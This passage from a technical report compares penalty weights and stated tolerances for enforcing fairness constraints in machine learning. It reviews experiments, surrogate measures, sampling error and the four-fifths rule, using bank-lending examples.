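| Fixed penalty | weight 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |
| SSL-ALM | lowest loss of 4 settings | 0.530 | 0.000 |
| SSL-ALM | highest loss of 4 settings | 0.542 | 0.000 |
| Switching subgradient | chosen from 9 settings | 0.519 | 0.001 |

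With a weight of 0.4, the fixed penalty did at least as well as the constrained methods. Kliachkin and colleagues call the final results comparable but object that the penalty needed preliminary runs to find that weight and was sensitive to it. The table supports the objection about sensitivity. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the loss by 0.075, while fivefold changes in SSL-ALM's two step sizes shifted its loss by at most 0.012 and left the violation at zero.

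The first objection is weaker because the constrained methods also needed preliminary runs. The researchers report four penalty weights, including zero, and four settings for SSL-ALM. For Stochastic Ghost, which solves small constrained problems at every step, they report 17 settings. The one they chose had a loss of 0.587 and a violation of 0.007.

The other experiment was harder for every method. It compared white and non-white people in Oklahoma, with a tolerance of only 0.005 on the difference between the two groups' losses. The penalty, from the software library fairret, was on the difference in accuracy instead, so its weight controlled the difference in losses only indirectly. A weight of 2 gave a loss of 0.421 and a violation of 0.012. A weight of 3 reduced the violation to 0.004 but raised the loss to 0.539, and a weight of 4 raised the loss to 0.676.

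A model that gives everyone a 50% chance of a high income has a loss of 0.693 in each group, so there is no gap between them. At a weight of 4, the penalized model was barely better than that. The switching method avoided violations only at settings with a loss of 0.626 or more. SSL-ALM and its unsmoothed version offered the best compromise, with a loss of about 0.445 and a violation of about 0.007. At another setting, the unsmoothed version had a loss of 0.422 and a violation of 0.011, almost the same as the fixed penalty at a weight of 2.

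### The penalty-barrier method

Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, propose an adaptive method that multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it. The factor is above 1 if the model violates the constraint and below 1 if the model is within it. Near the limit it is

$$1 + \frac{C(w) - \varepsilon}{p},$$

where $p$ is a positive number that controls how fast the weight reacts. If a gap exceeds its tolerance by 0.10, the factor is 1.2 at $p = 0.5$ and 2 at $p = 0.1$. One version of the method shrinks $p$ for constraints that the model keeps violating. To limit the effect of noise, the method averages each new weight with the old one.

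The method also adds a curved penalty to the loss, and noise in the mini-batches makes this penalty larger on average. Bosák and colleagues prove that this always makes the constraints stricter. The average increase is at most $\sigma^2/(2Bp)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the constraint measured on single records and $B$ is the mini-batch size. A small $p$ makes the weights react quickly, but it also allows a larger increase, which can rule out models that meet the bank's actual tolerance.

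They tested the method on census records from Florida, with six groups defined by sex and marital status, and from the Netherlands, with 18 groups defined by sex and age. The Dutch task was to predict whether a person had a high-level or low-level occupation. The average losses of any two groups could differ by at most 0.1, which gave 30 constraints for Florida and 306 for the Netherlands. The results are averages over five runs.

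| Method | Florida: loss | Florida: violation | Netherlands: loss | Netherlands: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.305 | 0.210 | 0.394 | 0.497 |
| Penalty-barrier | 0.350 | 0.002 | 0.470 | 0.006 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.351 | 0.000 | 0.478 | 0.003 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.623 | 0.000 | 0.669 | 0.000 |

The penalty-barrier method and SSL-ALM had nearly equal results, and both removed almost all of the violation with a moderate increase in loss. The switching method's loss was again close to 0.693, the loss of a model that learns nothing. But Bosák and colleagues didn't measure the loss and violation of a fixed penalty on these tasks, so we can't tell from their results whether a well-chosen weight would have done as well. They also measured everything on the training data.

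To get these figures, the researchers tried 360 combinations of settings for the penalty-barrier method and 100 for SSL-ALM, with five runs each, for a total of 1,800 and 500 training runs per dataset. A bank would need far fewer, and a large share of the settings worked reasonably well. But if the adaptive method also needed a search, comparing a single run of it with a full search for a penalty weight would be misleading.

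Their largest test had 9,900 constraints. The groups were the 100 classes of an image dataset, and the network had to have a similar loss on each. Ordinary training fitted the training images almost perfectly and so satisfied every constraint, which means a penalty weight of zero would have solved the problem. The penalty-barrier method also reached a loss near zero, but SSL-ALM ended at 4.58, close to the 4.61 of a model that gives every class the same probability.

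This test is more informative about running time. With 9,900 constraints, one pass through the data took 1.84 seconds with a fixed penalty, 1.98 with SSL-ALM and 2.26 with the penalty-barrier method. The times were almost the same with 100 constraints. Adaptive methods can therefore handle thousands of weights in one run, while a grid search becomes impractical beyond three or four.

Some failures occur with both fixed and adaptive weights. Bosák and colleagues construct a fairness problem for a network with a single ReLU unit, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training starts where the input is negative, the gradients of the loss and the constraint are both zero. The penalty weight only multiplies the constraint's gradient, so the parameters don't change however large the weight becomes.

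### Fairness layers

A fairness layer enforces the tolerance on the model's predictions without a penalty weight. In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar add such a layer to the end of a neural network. The layer replaces each batch of predictions with the closest batch that satisfies the constraint. In the two-group example with a tolerance of 0.05, it makes the same correction as before, shifting every prediction by 0.075. The layer is differentiable, so the network can learn with the correction in place.

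The layer was compared with projection and a fixed penalty. Projection trains an ordinary network and applies the same correction only after training. The fixed penalty had very poor accuracy in several tests. In the table, the image results are ranges over five network designs.

| Task | Tolerance | Layer | Projection | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not, accuracy | 0.001 | 81–92% | 81–89% | 50% |
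| Over or under 30, accuracy | 0.0001 | 67–81% | 67–77% | 55% |
| Hourly wages, squared error | 0.0001 | 0.0834 | 0.0838 | 0.0933 |

Whether this result is evidence against penalties depends on how the researchers chose the weights. In the image tasks, they chose from a list of candidates and gave priority to satisfying the constraints on validation data. The tolerances applied to logits, the scores before conversion to probabilities. For a prediction near 50%, a logit difference of 0.001 is only about 0.025 percentage points. The penalty was on the squared difference, and under such a penalty the difference shrinks slowly as the weight grows. In the two-group example with a base gap of 0.20, a squared penalty needs a weight of 0.75 to reach a tolerance of 0.05, but about 500 to reach 0.0001. The selected weights were therefore close to the very large ones in a separate "strict penalty" baseline,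 and accuracy was about the same as guessing.

Relaxing the tolerances tenfold improved the penalty method's accuracy only in some cases. In the smile task, accuracy rose to 70.5% with one network design and 64.5% with another, but stayed near 50% with the other three. In the age task, it didn't improve.

The low accuracy in a test on small-business loans has a similar explanation. The test used 2,102 applications and required the average logits for rural and other businesses to be within 0.01 of each other, and likewise for new and established businesses. The researchers tried to tune the penalty weight, but small increases often made the network predict the same outcome for everyone, so they gave up and reported only a weight of 1,000. At that weight the network also predicted the same outcome for everyone, and its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks applicants, was about 45% lower.

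A weight of 1,000 doesn't require such a collapse. A model with no gaps pays no penalty at any weight, and the projection results show that an accurate model can have very small gaps. If the network can use the two attributes as inputs, it can make nearly the same correction as the projection. The collapsed model is therefore very unlikely to minimize the penalized objective. More likely, the optimization failed because the penalty's gradient overwhelmed the loss's gradient, which is still a real drawback of large weights.

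The wage test used a coarse grid of penalty weights. It required the average prediction error to be within 0.0001 of zero for each of ten overlapping groups of employees. Weights of 0.01 and 1 each satisfied one of these constraints, a weight of 10 satisfied nine, and a weight of 100 satisfied all ten. At 100, the squared error was about 12% higher than with the layer. The squared error was slightly higher at 10 than at 100, which can't happen with exact minimizers, so at least one of these two runs must have stopped short of its minimum.

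The most useful comparison for ordinary tolerances used 32 artificial datasets and a limit of 0.05 on the difference between average predictions. The penalty was on the absolute difference, with its weight chosen on validation data. The layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of the datasets, depending on the batch sizes. Its median advantage over the other methods was about 8% with training batches of 2,000 and about 20% with batches of 256. Models trained with the penalty exceeded the limit fairly often on test data, in some cases by a factor of more than 15. These results are better evidence against a tuned penalty than the image results, though they come from artificial data.

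The layer has drawbacks that a penalty avoids. It requires each person's group at prediction time, information that lenders and employers often can't use. Each prediction also depends on who else is in the batch. In the age task, one network's accuracy was 77% with batches of 256 people but 59% with batches of 14. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues use an adaptive multiplier at prediction time, which lets the gap in individual batches exceed the tolerance as long as the average gap over many batches approaches it.

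### When to sweep the weights

Training at many penalty weights makes more sense if the bank wants the whole trade-off curve. Before a regulator or the bank's management sets a tolerance, they may want to know how much accuracy the model would lose at each level. Every penalized run that finds its minimum adds one point to the curve, and if the tolerance later changes from 0.05 to 0.10, the bank may already have a suitable model. A bank that only needs models for three countries, with tolerances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, can get them from three constrained runs if its adaptive method works without much tuning.

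A sweep over tolerances also traces the curve. It can reach points inside dents, and the bank can space the points evenly, whereas a sweep over weights often produces clusters. In the test with the 70% target, 13 of the 20 weights gave averages between 49.9% and 51.1%, so most of the runs produced nearly the same model. Choosing each new weight between the two neighboring results that are furthest apart is more efficient.

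Penalty weights have a clear advantage when trying another weight takes almost no computation. Mishler and Kennedy's closed-form solution and Menon and Williamson's threshold rule both allow this, because the bank does not have to retrain the underlying models for each new weight.

A similar saving is possible with a neural network that takes the penalty weight as an input. During training, the bank draws a weight at random from a range for each mini-batch, gives it to the network along with the applicants' data, and uses the same weight in the objective. The network can then make predictions for any weight in that range. Afterward, the bank measures the gap at many weights and, among those that meet its tolerance, chooses the one with the lowest loss. Because one network has to represent a whole family of models, it may be less accurate at any given weight than a network trained for that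 weight alone.

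## Does the implied tolerance hold for the real fairness measure and on new data?

A bank that finishes training with a gap of 0.05 may see a different gap when it uses the model on new applicants. The 0.05 is often the gap in a surrogate rather than in the acceptance rates, and it always comes from past applicants. More data reduces the sampling error but not the error from a poor surrogate.

### When the surrogate is zero and the gap is not

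Acceptance rates have no useful gradient for training, so most methods replace them with a surrogate in the penalty or constraint. The implied tolerance is then in the surrogate's units.

One such surrogate, the covariance that Zafar and colleagues bounded, is proportional to the difference between the groups' average scores. Suppose each group has five applicants, and the bank accepts anyone with a score above zero.

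| | Scores in A | Scores in B | Covariance | Acceptance rates in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1, 1, 1, 1, −4 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 4 | 0 | 80%, 20% |
| All scores raised by 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 0 | 80%, 100% |
| All scores raised by 5 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 0 | 100%, 100% |

The covariance is zero in every row, while the gap is 0.60, 0.20 and 0. One extreme score in each group offsets the other four. Raising every score by the same amount changes who gets a loan but not the difference between the groups' average scores. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that a classifier can satisfy a surrogate like this covariance perfectly and still be highly unfair.

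Lombardi and colleagues give a similar example with a constraint that each of two answers must go to half of the cases. The constraint can be made differentiable by letting the answers take any value between 0 and 1. A model then satisfies it by predicting 0.5 for every case, which makes the predictions completely uncertain instead of balanced.

The problem is worse for flexible models. Lohaus and colleagues trained kernel classifiers on 1,000 census records with a limit on the covariance. When they allowed the classifiers to be complex, changing the limit had no effect on the acceptance gap. A complex model can shift the scores of a few people a long way, which moves the averages but barely changes the acceptance rates. They also examined an earlier method that bounds the gap from above and below with convex constraints. On their example data, no model satisfied those constraints with equal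 limits of 1.13 or less in each direction, and a limit above 1 guarantees nothing because the gap can't exceed 1.

Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, showed that one outlier can greatly reduce the accuracy of a model trained with a fairness penalty. On a small artificial dataset, they searched for a penalty weight that reduced the acceptance gap to 0.03. With the average-score surrogate, the resulting model was 74% accurate. When they added an outlier that the ordinary model already classified correctly, accuracy at the same gap fell to 53%.

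They also proved that a penalty on average scores can leave the objective with no minimum. Suppose the groups are equal in size, 10% of A and 2% of B have a certain occupation, and half of those people repay. Each unit decrease in the coefficient for that occupation raises the logistic loss by at most 0.03, because the loss rises only for the 3% of applicants who have the occupation and repay. It also lowers the difference between the average scores by 0.08. At any weight above 0.03/0.08, or 0.375, the total therefore falls without limit as the coefficient goes to minus infinity, and there is no minimizer to which Everett's theorem could apply. On census data, the threshold was only about 0.066 for an indicator for protective-service jobs. A neural network can learn a feature that lowers the threshold further.

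### Surrogates that bound the true gap

One remedy is to use a surrogate that is never smaller than the gap. If A has the higher acceptance rate, the gap is the share of A accepted plus the share of B rejected, minus 1. Bendekgey and Sudderth replaced each yes-or-no decision in this sum with a smooth function that is at least as large, so if the surrogate is 0.05, the gap is at most 0.05.

The guarantee is hard to use directly because the bound is loose. With Bendekgey and Sudderth's logistic surrogate, a model that scores everyone zero has a gap of zero but a surrogate value of 1. To bring the surrogate down to 0.05, the model would have to score B well above A on average. They therefore recommend varying the penalty weight and tracking the true gap. A bank that used the surrogate as a constraint would have to search for the right limit in a similar way, so it would lose the main advantage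 of stating a tolerance.

A tighter surrogate avoids this search. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) uses S-shaped functions that rise from 0 to 1 around the cutoff. Suppose every applicant's surrogate value is within $\gamma$ of 0 or 1, and the two groups' average surrogate values differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the groups' acceptance rates, with $a \ge b$.

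1. Each accepted applicant has a value at most $\gamma$ below 1, so $a$ exceeds the average value in A by at most $\gamma a$.
2. Each rejected applicant has a value at most $\gamma$ above 0, so $b$ falls short of the average value in B by at most $\gamma(1-b)$.
3. Together these give $a - b \le \varepsilon + \gamma\,(1 + a - b)$, and therefore

$$a - b \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon + \gamma}{1 - \gamma}.$$

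Khatti and colleagues state the bound as $\varepsilon + \gamma$, which is slightly too small. Suppose everyone in group A has a surrogate value of 0.8, while three quarters of group B have a value of 1 and the rest have 0.2. Both averages are 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, their bound is 0.20, but the acceptance rates are 100% and 75%, a gap of 0.25. The error hardly matters for a steep surrogate. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, their bound is 0.060 and the correct one is 0.061. No such bound exists for the covariance, because scores have no upper limit.

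They tested the surrogates on census incomes and law school records, requiring the lower acceptance rate to be at least a stated fraction of the higher one. With an ordinary sigmoid, the achieved ratio missed the required one by a wide margin. Their networks output numbers between 0 and 1, so if the cutoff is 0.5, the sigmoid of the output's distance from the cutoff ranges only from 0.38 to 0.62. The ratio of the surrogate averages then can't fall below 0.61, even if the model accepts all of one group and none of the other. When they multiplied the distance by 50, the achieved ratios closely matched the required ones. With a covariance constraint, they could not easily tell which limit would give a particular ratio.

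Khatti and colleagues also compared the constraint with a penalty on the squared surrogate gap. On the law school data, a larger penalty weight did not always reduce unfairness, which they attribute to harder optimization. Their main results are on training data, but they report similar results on test data.

However, a model that meets a limit on the true rates isn't necessarily useful. On the census data, the model that met the 80% rule had an accuracy of 81.4%. After a second fairness limit was added, accuracy fell to 69.3% for men and 88.8% for women. A model that answered "low income" for everyone would have almost exactly the same accuracy, and it would satisfy any limit on the ratio because both acceptance rates would be zero.

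### The best classifier for a given weight

The covariance surrogate has a better property than these failures suggest. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, worked out when minimizing a surrogate objective produces the classifier that minimizes the true penalized objective. For an applicant with a probability $\eta$ of repaying and a probability $\bar\eta$ of belonging to A, let

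$$S = \eta - \lambda\,(\bar\eta - \pi),$$

where $\pi$ is A's share of applicants. If A has the higher acceptance rate, Menon and Williamson's threshold rule, which gives the best classifier, accepts the applicant when $S$ is above one half. (With equal groups, $\lambda$ in this formula is twice the weight on the acceptance gap.)

Suppose the bank minimizes the logistic loss plus $\lambda$ times the covariance. For this applicant, the objective at score $t$ is $\log(1 + e^t) - St$. Its derivative is zero where the sigmoid of $t$ equals $S$, so the score is positive exactly when $S$ exceeds $1/2$. The surrogate therefore leads to the right decision for everyone. For example, if the groups are equal, an applicant with $\eta = 0.55$ and $\bar\eta = 0.8$ has $S = 0.49$ at $\lambda = 0.2$, and the bank rejects the applicant under both objectives.

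This is compatible with the finding that zero covariance doesn't mean a zero gap. For a given weight, the surrogate finds the right classifier, which by Everett's theorem has the lowest error for its true gap. But the bank can't work out that gap from the covariance and has to measure it.

The general conditions concern the slopes of the surrogate functions at a score of zero, where the decision changes. One condition is that the difference between the slopes for positive and negative cases is the same in the loss as in the fairness term. The logistic loss meets this condition when paired with the covariance. The exponential loss is twice as steep as the logistic loss at zero, so with the same covariance term it produces the best classifier for half the intended weight.

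The result assumes that the bank knows the whole population and can give each applicant any score, so an outlier can still distort a linear model. It also holds only up to a maximum weight. If $S$ is below 0 or above 1 for some applicants, their scores diverge, much as the occupation coefficient did. In a simulation, the maximum weight was 1.1808, and the results worsened sharply above it.

Song and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 150,000 consumer credit records. They compared how often the model identified future serious delinquents among borrowers under 25 and older borrowers. The gap was 0.127 without a penalty, fell to 0.0015 at $\lambda = 0.9$ with almost no change in the cost of errors, and rose to 0.489 at $\lambda = 2$. Their fairness term is signed and linear in the score, so it keeps rewarding further changes after the gap has closed.

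### What the penalized scores estimate

A fairness term can also change which quantity a model's predictions estimate. A model that minimizes squared error estimates the expected outcome, such as the probability of repayment, while one that minimizes the error rate estimates the more likely outcome. Finocchiaro (2024) proved in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* that, under mild conditions, adding a penalty leaves the estimated quantity unchanged for every possible population only if minimizing the penalty alone would estimate the same quantity.

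Penalties on gaps in acceptance rates, true positive rates or false positive rates fail this test. For example, suppose each group has one applicant, the first with a 90% chance of repaying and the second with a 20% chance. Accepting only the first gives an expected error rate of 0.15 and an acceptance-rate gap of 1, while accepting both gives an expected error rate of 0.45 and no gap. At any weight above 0.3 on this gap, the penalized solution accepts both, although the second applicant will probably default. A constraint that requires a zero gap has the same effect.

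This matters if the bank uses the scores for anything besides the decision. In the earlier example with squared error, a tolerance of 0.05 moved the average predictions from 0.70 and 0.50 to 0.625 and 0.575. If the bank used the adjusted predictions to set interest rates, it would overestimate the risk of lending to A and underestimate the risk of lending to B.

Finocchiaro found that two other kinds of penalty pass the test. One is for multicalibration, which requires predictions to match actual outcomes on average within each of many groups. The other is for bounded group loss, which limits each group's loss. Both can still improve a model that isn't flexible enough to predict perfectly, but neither is designed to equalize acceptance rates.

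### Sampling error

Computing the true acceptance rates removes the surrogate from the problem, but rates in a sample still differ from those among future applicants. If the model accepts shares $a$ and $b$ of $n_A$ and $n_B$ people, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n_A} + \frac{b(1-b)}{n_B}}.$$

If the bank applies a finished model to people it did not use in training and measures acceptance rates of 52.5% and 47.5%, the measured gap is 5 percentage points. The sampling error in this gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of people measured, so halving the error takes four times as many people. The smaller group usually contributes most of the error.

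| People in A and B | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.006 to 0.094 |
| 1,900 and 100 | 0.051 | −0.050 to 0.150 |
| 4,000 and 4,000 | 0.011 | 0.028 to 0.072 |

With 100 people in B, the bank can't tell which group the model favors. To get an interval of ±0.01, it would need about 19,000 people in each group.

The credit study covers 150,000 borrowers, but only about 217 were both under 25 and seriously delinquent. If the model identifies 36% of them, as it did for delinquents overall without a penalty, the margin of error on that share is about ±0.065. The reported gap of 0.0015 is therefore compatible with a true gap of several percentage points. Song and colleagues also chose $\lambda = 0.9$ using the same predictions, which makes the reported gap look smaller than it would on new borrowers.

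### Overfitting the gap

On training data the error is also biased, because training selects a model whose gap is small on those particular people. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias on the COMPAS data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Ordinary training and three fairness penalties all produced larger gaps on test data than on training data, especially when the training set was small. Some penalties made this difference slightly smaller than ordinary training did, but others made it up to twice as large.

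Laakom and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the expected increase. The simplest bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ if the amount of information the model retains about the training people's features and groups stays fixed. It is smallest when the groups are equal in size. With groups of 1,900 and 100 people instead of 1,000 each, it is about five times as large.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The training gap carries over to the population only if the information the model retains grows more slowly than the number of people and no group is vanishingly small. Retaining little about group membership isn't enough, because the model can still overfit the other features. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) builds a bound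 of this kind into training, so the trained model comes with a guarantee on both its accuracy and its fairness.

A constraint doesn't generalize better than a penalty. If both produce the same model from the same data, the gap on new applicants is the same whichever form was used. The gap on the training data often equals the tolerance exactly, both in a constrained run and in a penalized run after a successful search for the weight. Even without overfitting, sampling error would then put the true gap above the tolerance about half the time.

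### Setting the weights on held-out data

The choice of data for setting the weight matters more than the choice between a penalty and a constraint. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) fit the model's parameters on training data but update the multipliers on a separate validation set. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, and the current model has a gap of 0.03 on the training data and 0.07 on the validation data. An ordinary adaptive multiplier would fall because the training gap is within the tolerance, whereas their method raises the multiplier because the validation gap exceeds it.

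The bound on the violation doesn't depend on the model's complexity, because the validation data affect only a few multipliers instead of all the parameters. The proofs cover randomized classifiers and need either a solver that comes close to the global minimum or strongly convex surrogate losses. In experiments, simpler versions without these guarantees also satisfied the constraints better on new data.

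A bank with fixed penalties can do much the same by training at several weights and comparing the gaps on validation data. Choosing among many models makes the chosen model's measured gap less reliable. With 1,000 people per group, the 95% margin of error for one model's gap is about ±0.044. If the margins must hold for 20 models at once, a standard correction widens each to about ±0.068, regardless of how many parameters the models have.

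Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, give an explicit rate for a method that adjusts a finished model. They require stated shares of each group to fall below stated scores, for example 40% below a lending cutoff, instead of matching the groups' whole distributions. They set the multipliers on a separate sample of $N$ people and round predictions to $K$ possible values. The expected size of the largest violation is then at most

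$$c\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N} + \frac{K^2}{N}\right),$$

where $c$ depends on the groups, including the size of the smallest one. The bound holds however inaccurate the original model is. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $K = 10$, both terms are 0.01. With $K = 100$, the second term is 1, which makes the bound useless, and the bank would need a million people to bring it back to 0.01. A coarser grid makes fairness easier to guarantee but costs some accuracy.

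The second sample doesn't need to include outcomes, so a bank could use recent applicants whose loans are not yet due. However, Charpentier and colleagues assume the model is given each person's group when it makes a prediction. For equal opportunity, the bank would also need to know who repays.

### Measuring and reporting the gap

The bank can check any finished model in the same way, whether it used a penalty or a constraint:

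1. Set aside a test sample before training, and don't use it to fit the model or to choose the weight, the tolerance or the cutoff.
2. Apply the final cutoff to the test sample and calculate the difference between the acceptance rates, not the surrogate. For equal opportunity, include only people who repaid.
3. Report the difference with its 95% interval and the number of people in each group.
4. Compare the whole interval with the tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.05, it must lie between −0.05 and 0.05. With acceptance rates near 50%, the measured gap can then be at most about 0.006 with 1,000 people per group, or 0.03 with 5,000.
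5. If the interval is too wide, collect more data on the smaller group. If the gap itself is too large, retrain with a stricter tolerance or a larger weight, and test the new model on people who played no part in that decision.
6. Repeat the measurement when the mix of applicants changes, because the interval covers only people like those in the test sample.

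## Should a fairness requirement be stated as a tolerance or as a weight?

The bank needs a tolerance to judge whether a measured gap is acceptable. If it has chosen only a weight, it has nothing to compare the gap with. A tolerance therefore suits a limit that the bank must meet, while a weight suits an aim that it is willing to trade against accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues make the same distinction, with constraints for non-negotiable requirements and penalties for soft preferences. It is harder to say whether a given fairness aim is a requirement or a preference, and how much the written form matters if the bank measures the gap anyway.

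### Changes that nobody notices

Suppose the bank has promised a gap of at most 0.05. In the two-group example with a base gap of 0.20, it keeps the promise with a weight of 0.075. If an engineer then lowers the weight to 0.05 to improve accuracy, the squared error falls by about 0.003, but the gap doubles to 0.10. In the training log, this looks like any other change of setting. With a constrained method, the engineer would have had to change the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.10, and anyone reading the log could see that the allowed gap had doubled.

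Ramirez and colleagues consider this loss of accountability a more fundamental problem than the effort of searching for a weight. A stated level is a true or false claim about the model, so outsiders can check and contest it. Ramirez and colleagues describe a classifier that is supposed to have no gap. Its developers allow a small one in exchange for accuracy, then evaluate the model by accuracy alone and never state the gap.

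Another advantage of tolerances is that tightening the limit on one goal leaves the limits on the others in place. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues designed their constrained method for several goals at once, including fairness, recall (the share of positive cases that a model finds) and churn (how often a new model's decisions differ from the old one's). With weights, increasing the weight on one goal can worsen the result on another. In the earlier choice between models X and Y, both weights were 0.1. Doubling only the weight on the gap among applicants who would repay switches the solution to Y, which raises the gap in acceptance rates from 0.10 to 0.12. A tolerance of 0.10 on the acceptance-rate gap would have ruled Y out.

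One reply is that the bank can publish a tolerance and still train with a penalty. If it rejects any model whose measured gap exceeds 0.05, its promise is as easy to check as if it had used a constrained solver. A tolerance in a private configuration file makes nobody accountable. The argument therefore supports publishing a tolerance more than any particular way of training.

A fairness requirement can also change while its tolerance stays the same. In the first example of this report, the gap in acceptance rates was 0.20 among all applicants but only 0.05 among those who would repay. A bank that switched from the first measure to the second could keep its tolerance at 0.05 and meet it without changing any decisions. A tolerance makes the requirement checkable only if the bank also fixes the measure, the groups and the data.

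### The four-fifths rule

The best-known stated threshold comes from US employment law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This rule limits the ratio between the two rates, so the difference it allows depends on how selective the employer is.

| Highest selection rate | Lowest rate under the four-fifths rule | Lowest rate with a tolerance of 0.05 |
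|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 85% |
| 60% | 48% | 55% |
| 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 4% | 0% |

If an employer hires one in twenty applicants from one group, a tolerance of 0.05 on the difference in hiring rates would allow it to hire nobody from the other. The four-fifths rule requires the lower rate $b$ to be at least 80% of the higher rate $a$. This is stricter when $a$ is 5%, but it allows a gap of 18 percentage points when $a$ is 90%. The rule can be written as the linear constraint $0.8a - b \le 0$, and an employer could penalize $0.8a - b$. If it penalizes $a - b$ instead, the implied tolerance is on the difference, and the employer has to check the ratio separately.

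The four-fifths rule has always been a rule of thumb, though developers often take it for a legal test. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, trace it to guidelines that four federal agencies issued in 1978 for deciding which employers to scrutinize. Courts have found a ratio below four-fifths neither necessary nor sufficient for disparate impact, meaning a practice that disproportionately screens out a group, whatever the intent. One reason is that the ratio ignores sample size. A firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has the same ratio of hiring rates, 0.67, as one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for favoring women instead.

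The rule's standing weakened further in June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers toward race-based decisions. That reasoning seems to apply to an employer that trains a hiring model toward a racial target, whether through a tolerance or a weight. The opinion does not amend Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out.

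The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had already moved to close pending charges that alleged only disparate impact, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025). It has since asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No later step has been reported, so the guidelines were apparently still in force in early December 2026. An employer that builds the four-fifths ratio into a model now may soon be following a threshold that no federal agency uses, and meeting it was never a complete defense in court.

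Even so, the episode fits the accountability argument. The government has had to give reasons for dropping a published threshold, and people who disagree know exactly what they would lose.

### What a weight does better

Some fairness aims have no natural threshold. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may better describe a soft preference, or a proxy for which nobody can name a clear limit. A constraint then draws a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable models than the problem warrants. If the bank has no reason to think a gap of 0.051 is worse in kind than one of 0.049, a tolerance of 0.05 makes a distinction the bank doesn't believe in. A tolerance also doesn't reward a model for reducing the gap below the required level.

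A weight also sets how much the bank will give up for each unit of reduction in the gap, and the bank can apply that rate everywhere. Suppose it lends in three regions with equal numbers of applicants, two equal groups in each, and base gaps of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. It can impose a tolerance of 0.05 in every region or use a weight of 0.125 for all three.

| Base gap | Gap with tolerance 0.05 | Added squared error | Lagrange multiplier | Gap with weight 0.125 | Added squared error |
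|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0056 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.0306 | 0.175 | 0.15 | 0.0156 |
| Total | 0.15 | 0.0369 | | 0.15 | 0.0281 |

The gaps add up to 0.15 under either the tolerance or the common weight, but the common weight adds about a quarter less error. Under the tolerance, removing the last bit of gap adds seven times as much error in the third region as in the first. With the common weight, removing gap adds at most 0.125 of error per unit in any region. By Everett's theorem, applied to the total loss and the total gap, no other way of reaching a total gap of 0.15 adds less error than the common weight.

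Applicants in the third region have good reason to object, though, because their gap is three times the tolerance and perfect parity elsewhere doesn't help them. Using the same penalty weight in every region makes sense only if a smaller gap in one region can make up for a larger gap in another. That may be reasonable for a bank deciding where to do more than the law requires, but not if each applicant is entitled to the same limit.

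### The price of a tolerance

A constrained run also produces a Lagrange multiplier, which gives the rate at which the squared error rises as the tolerance tightens. For non-convex problems this rate is only approximate, with an error that depends on the duality gap, as Barthakur and Chamon (2025) note in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*. In the second region, the multiplier at a tolerance of 0.05 is 0.075. Tightening the tolerance to 0.04 should add about 0.00075 to the squared error, and the exact increase is 0.00078.

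In a constrained run, we choose the largest allowed gap and get the multiplier, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that gap is tightened. In a penalized run, we choose this rate as the weight and get the gap that results. With a hinge penalty, the weight is only an upper limit on the rate, because any weight above the multiplier gives the same gap.

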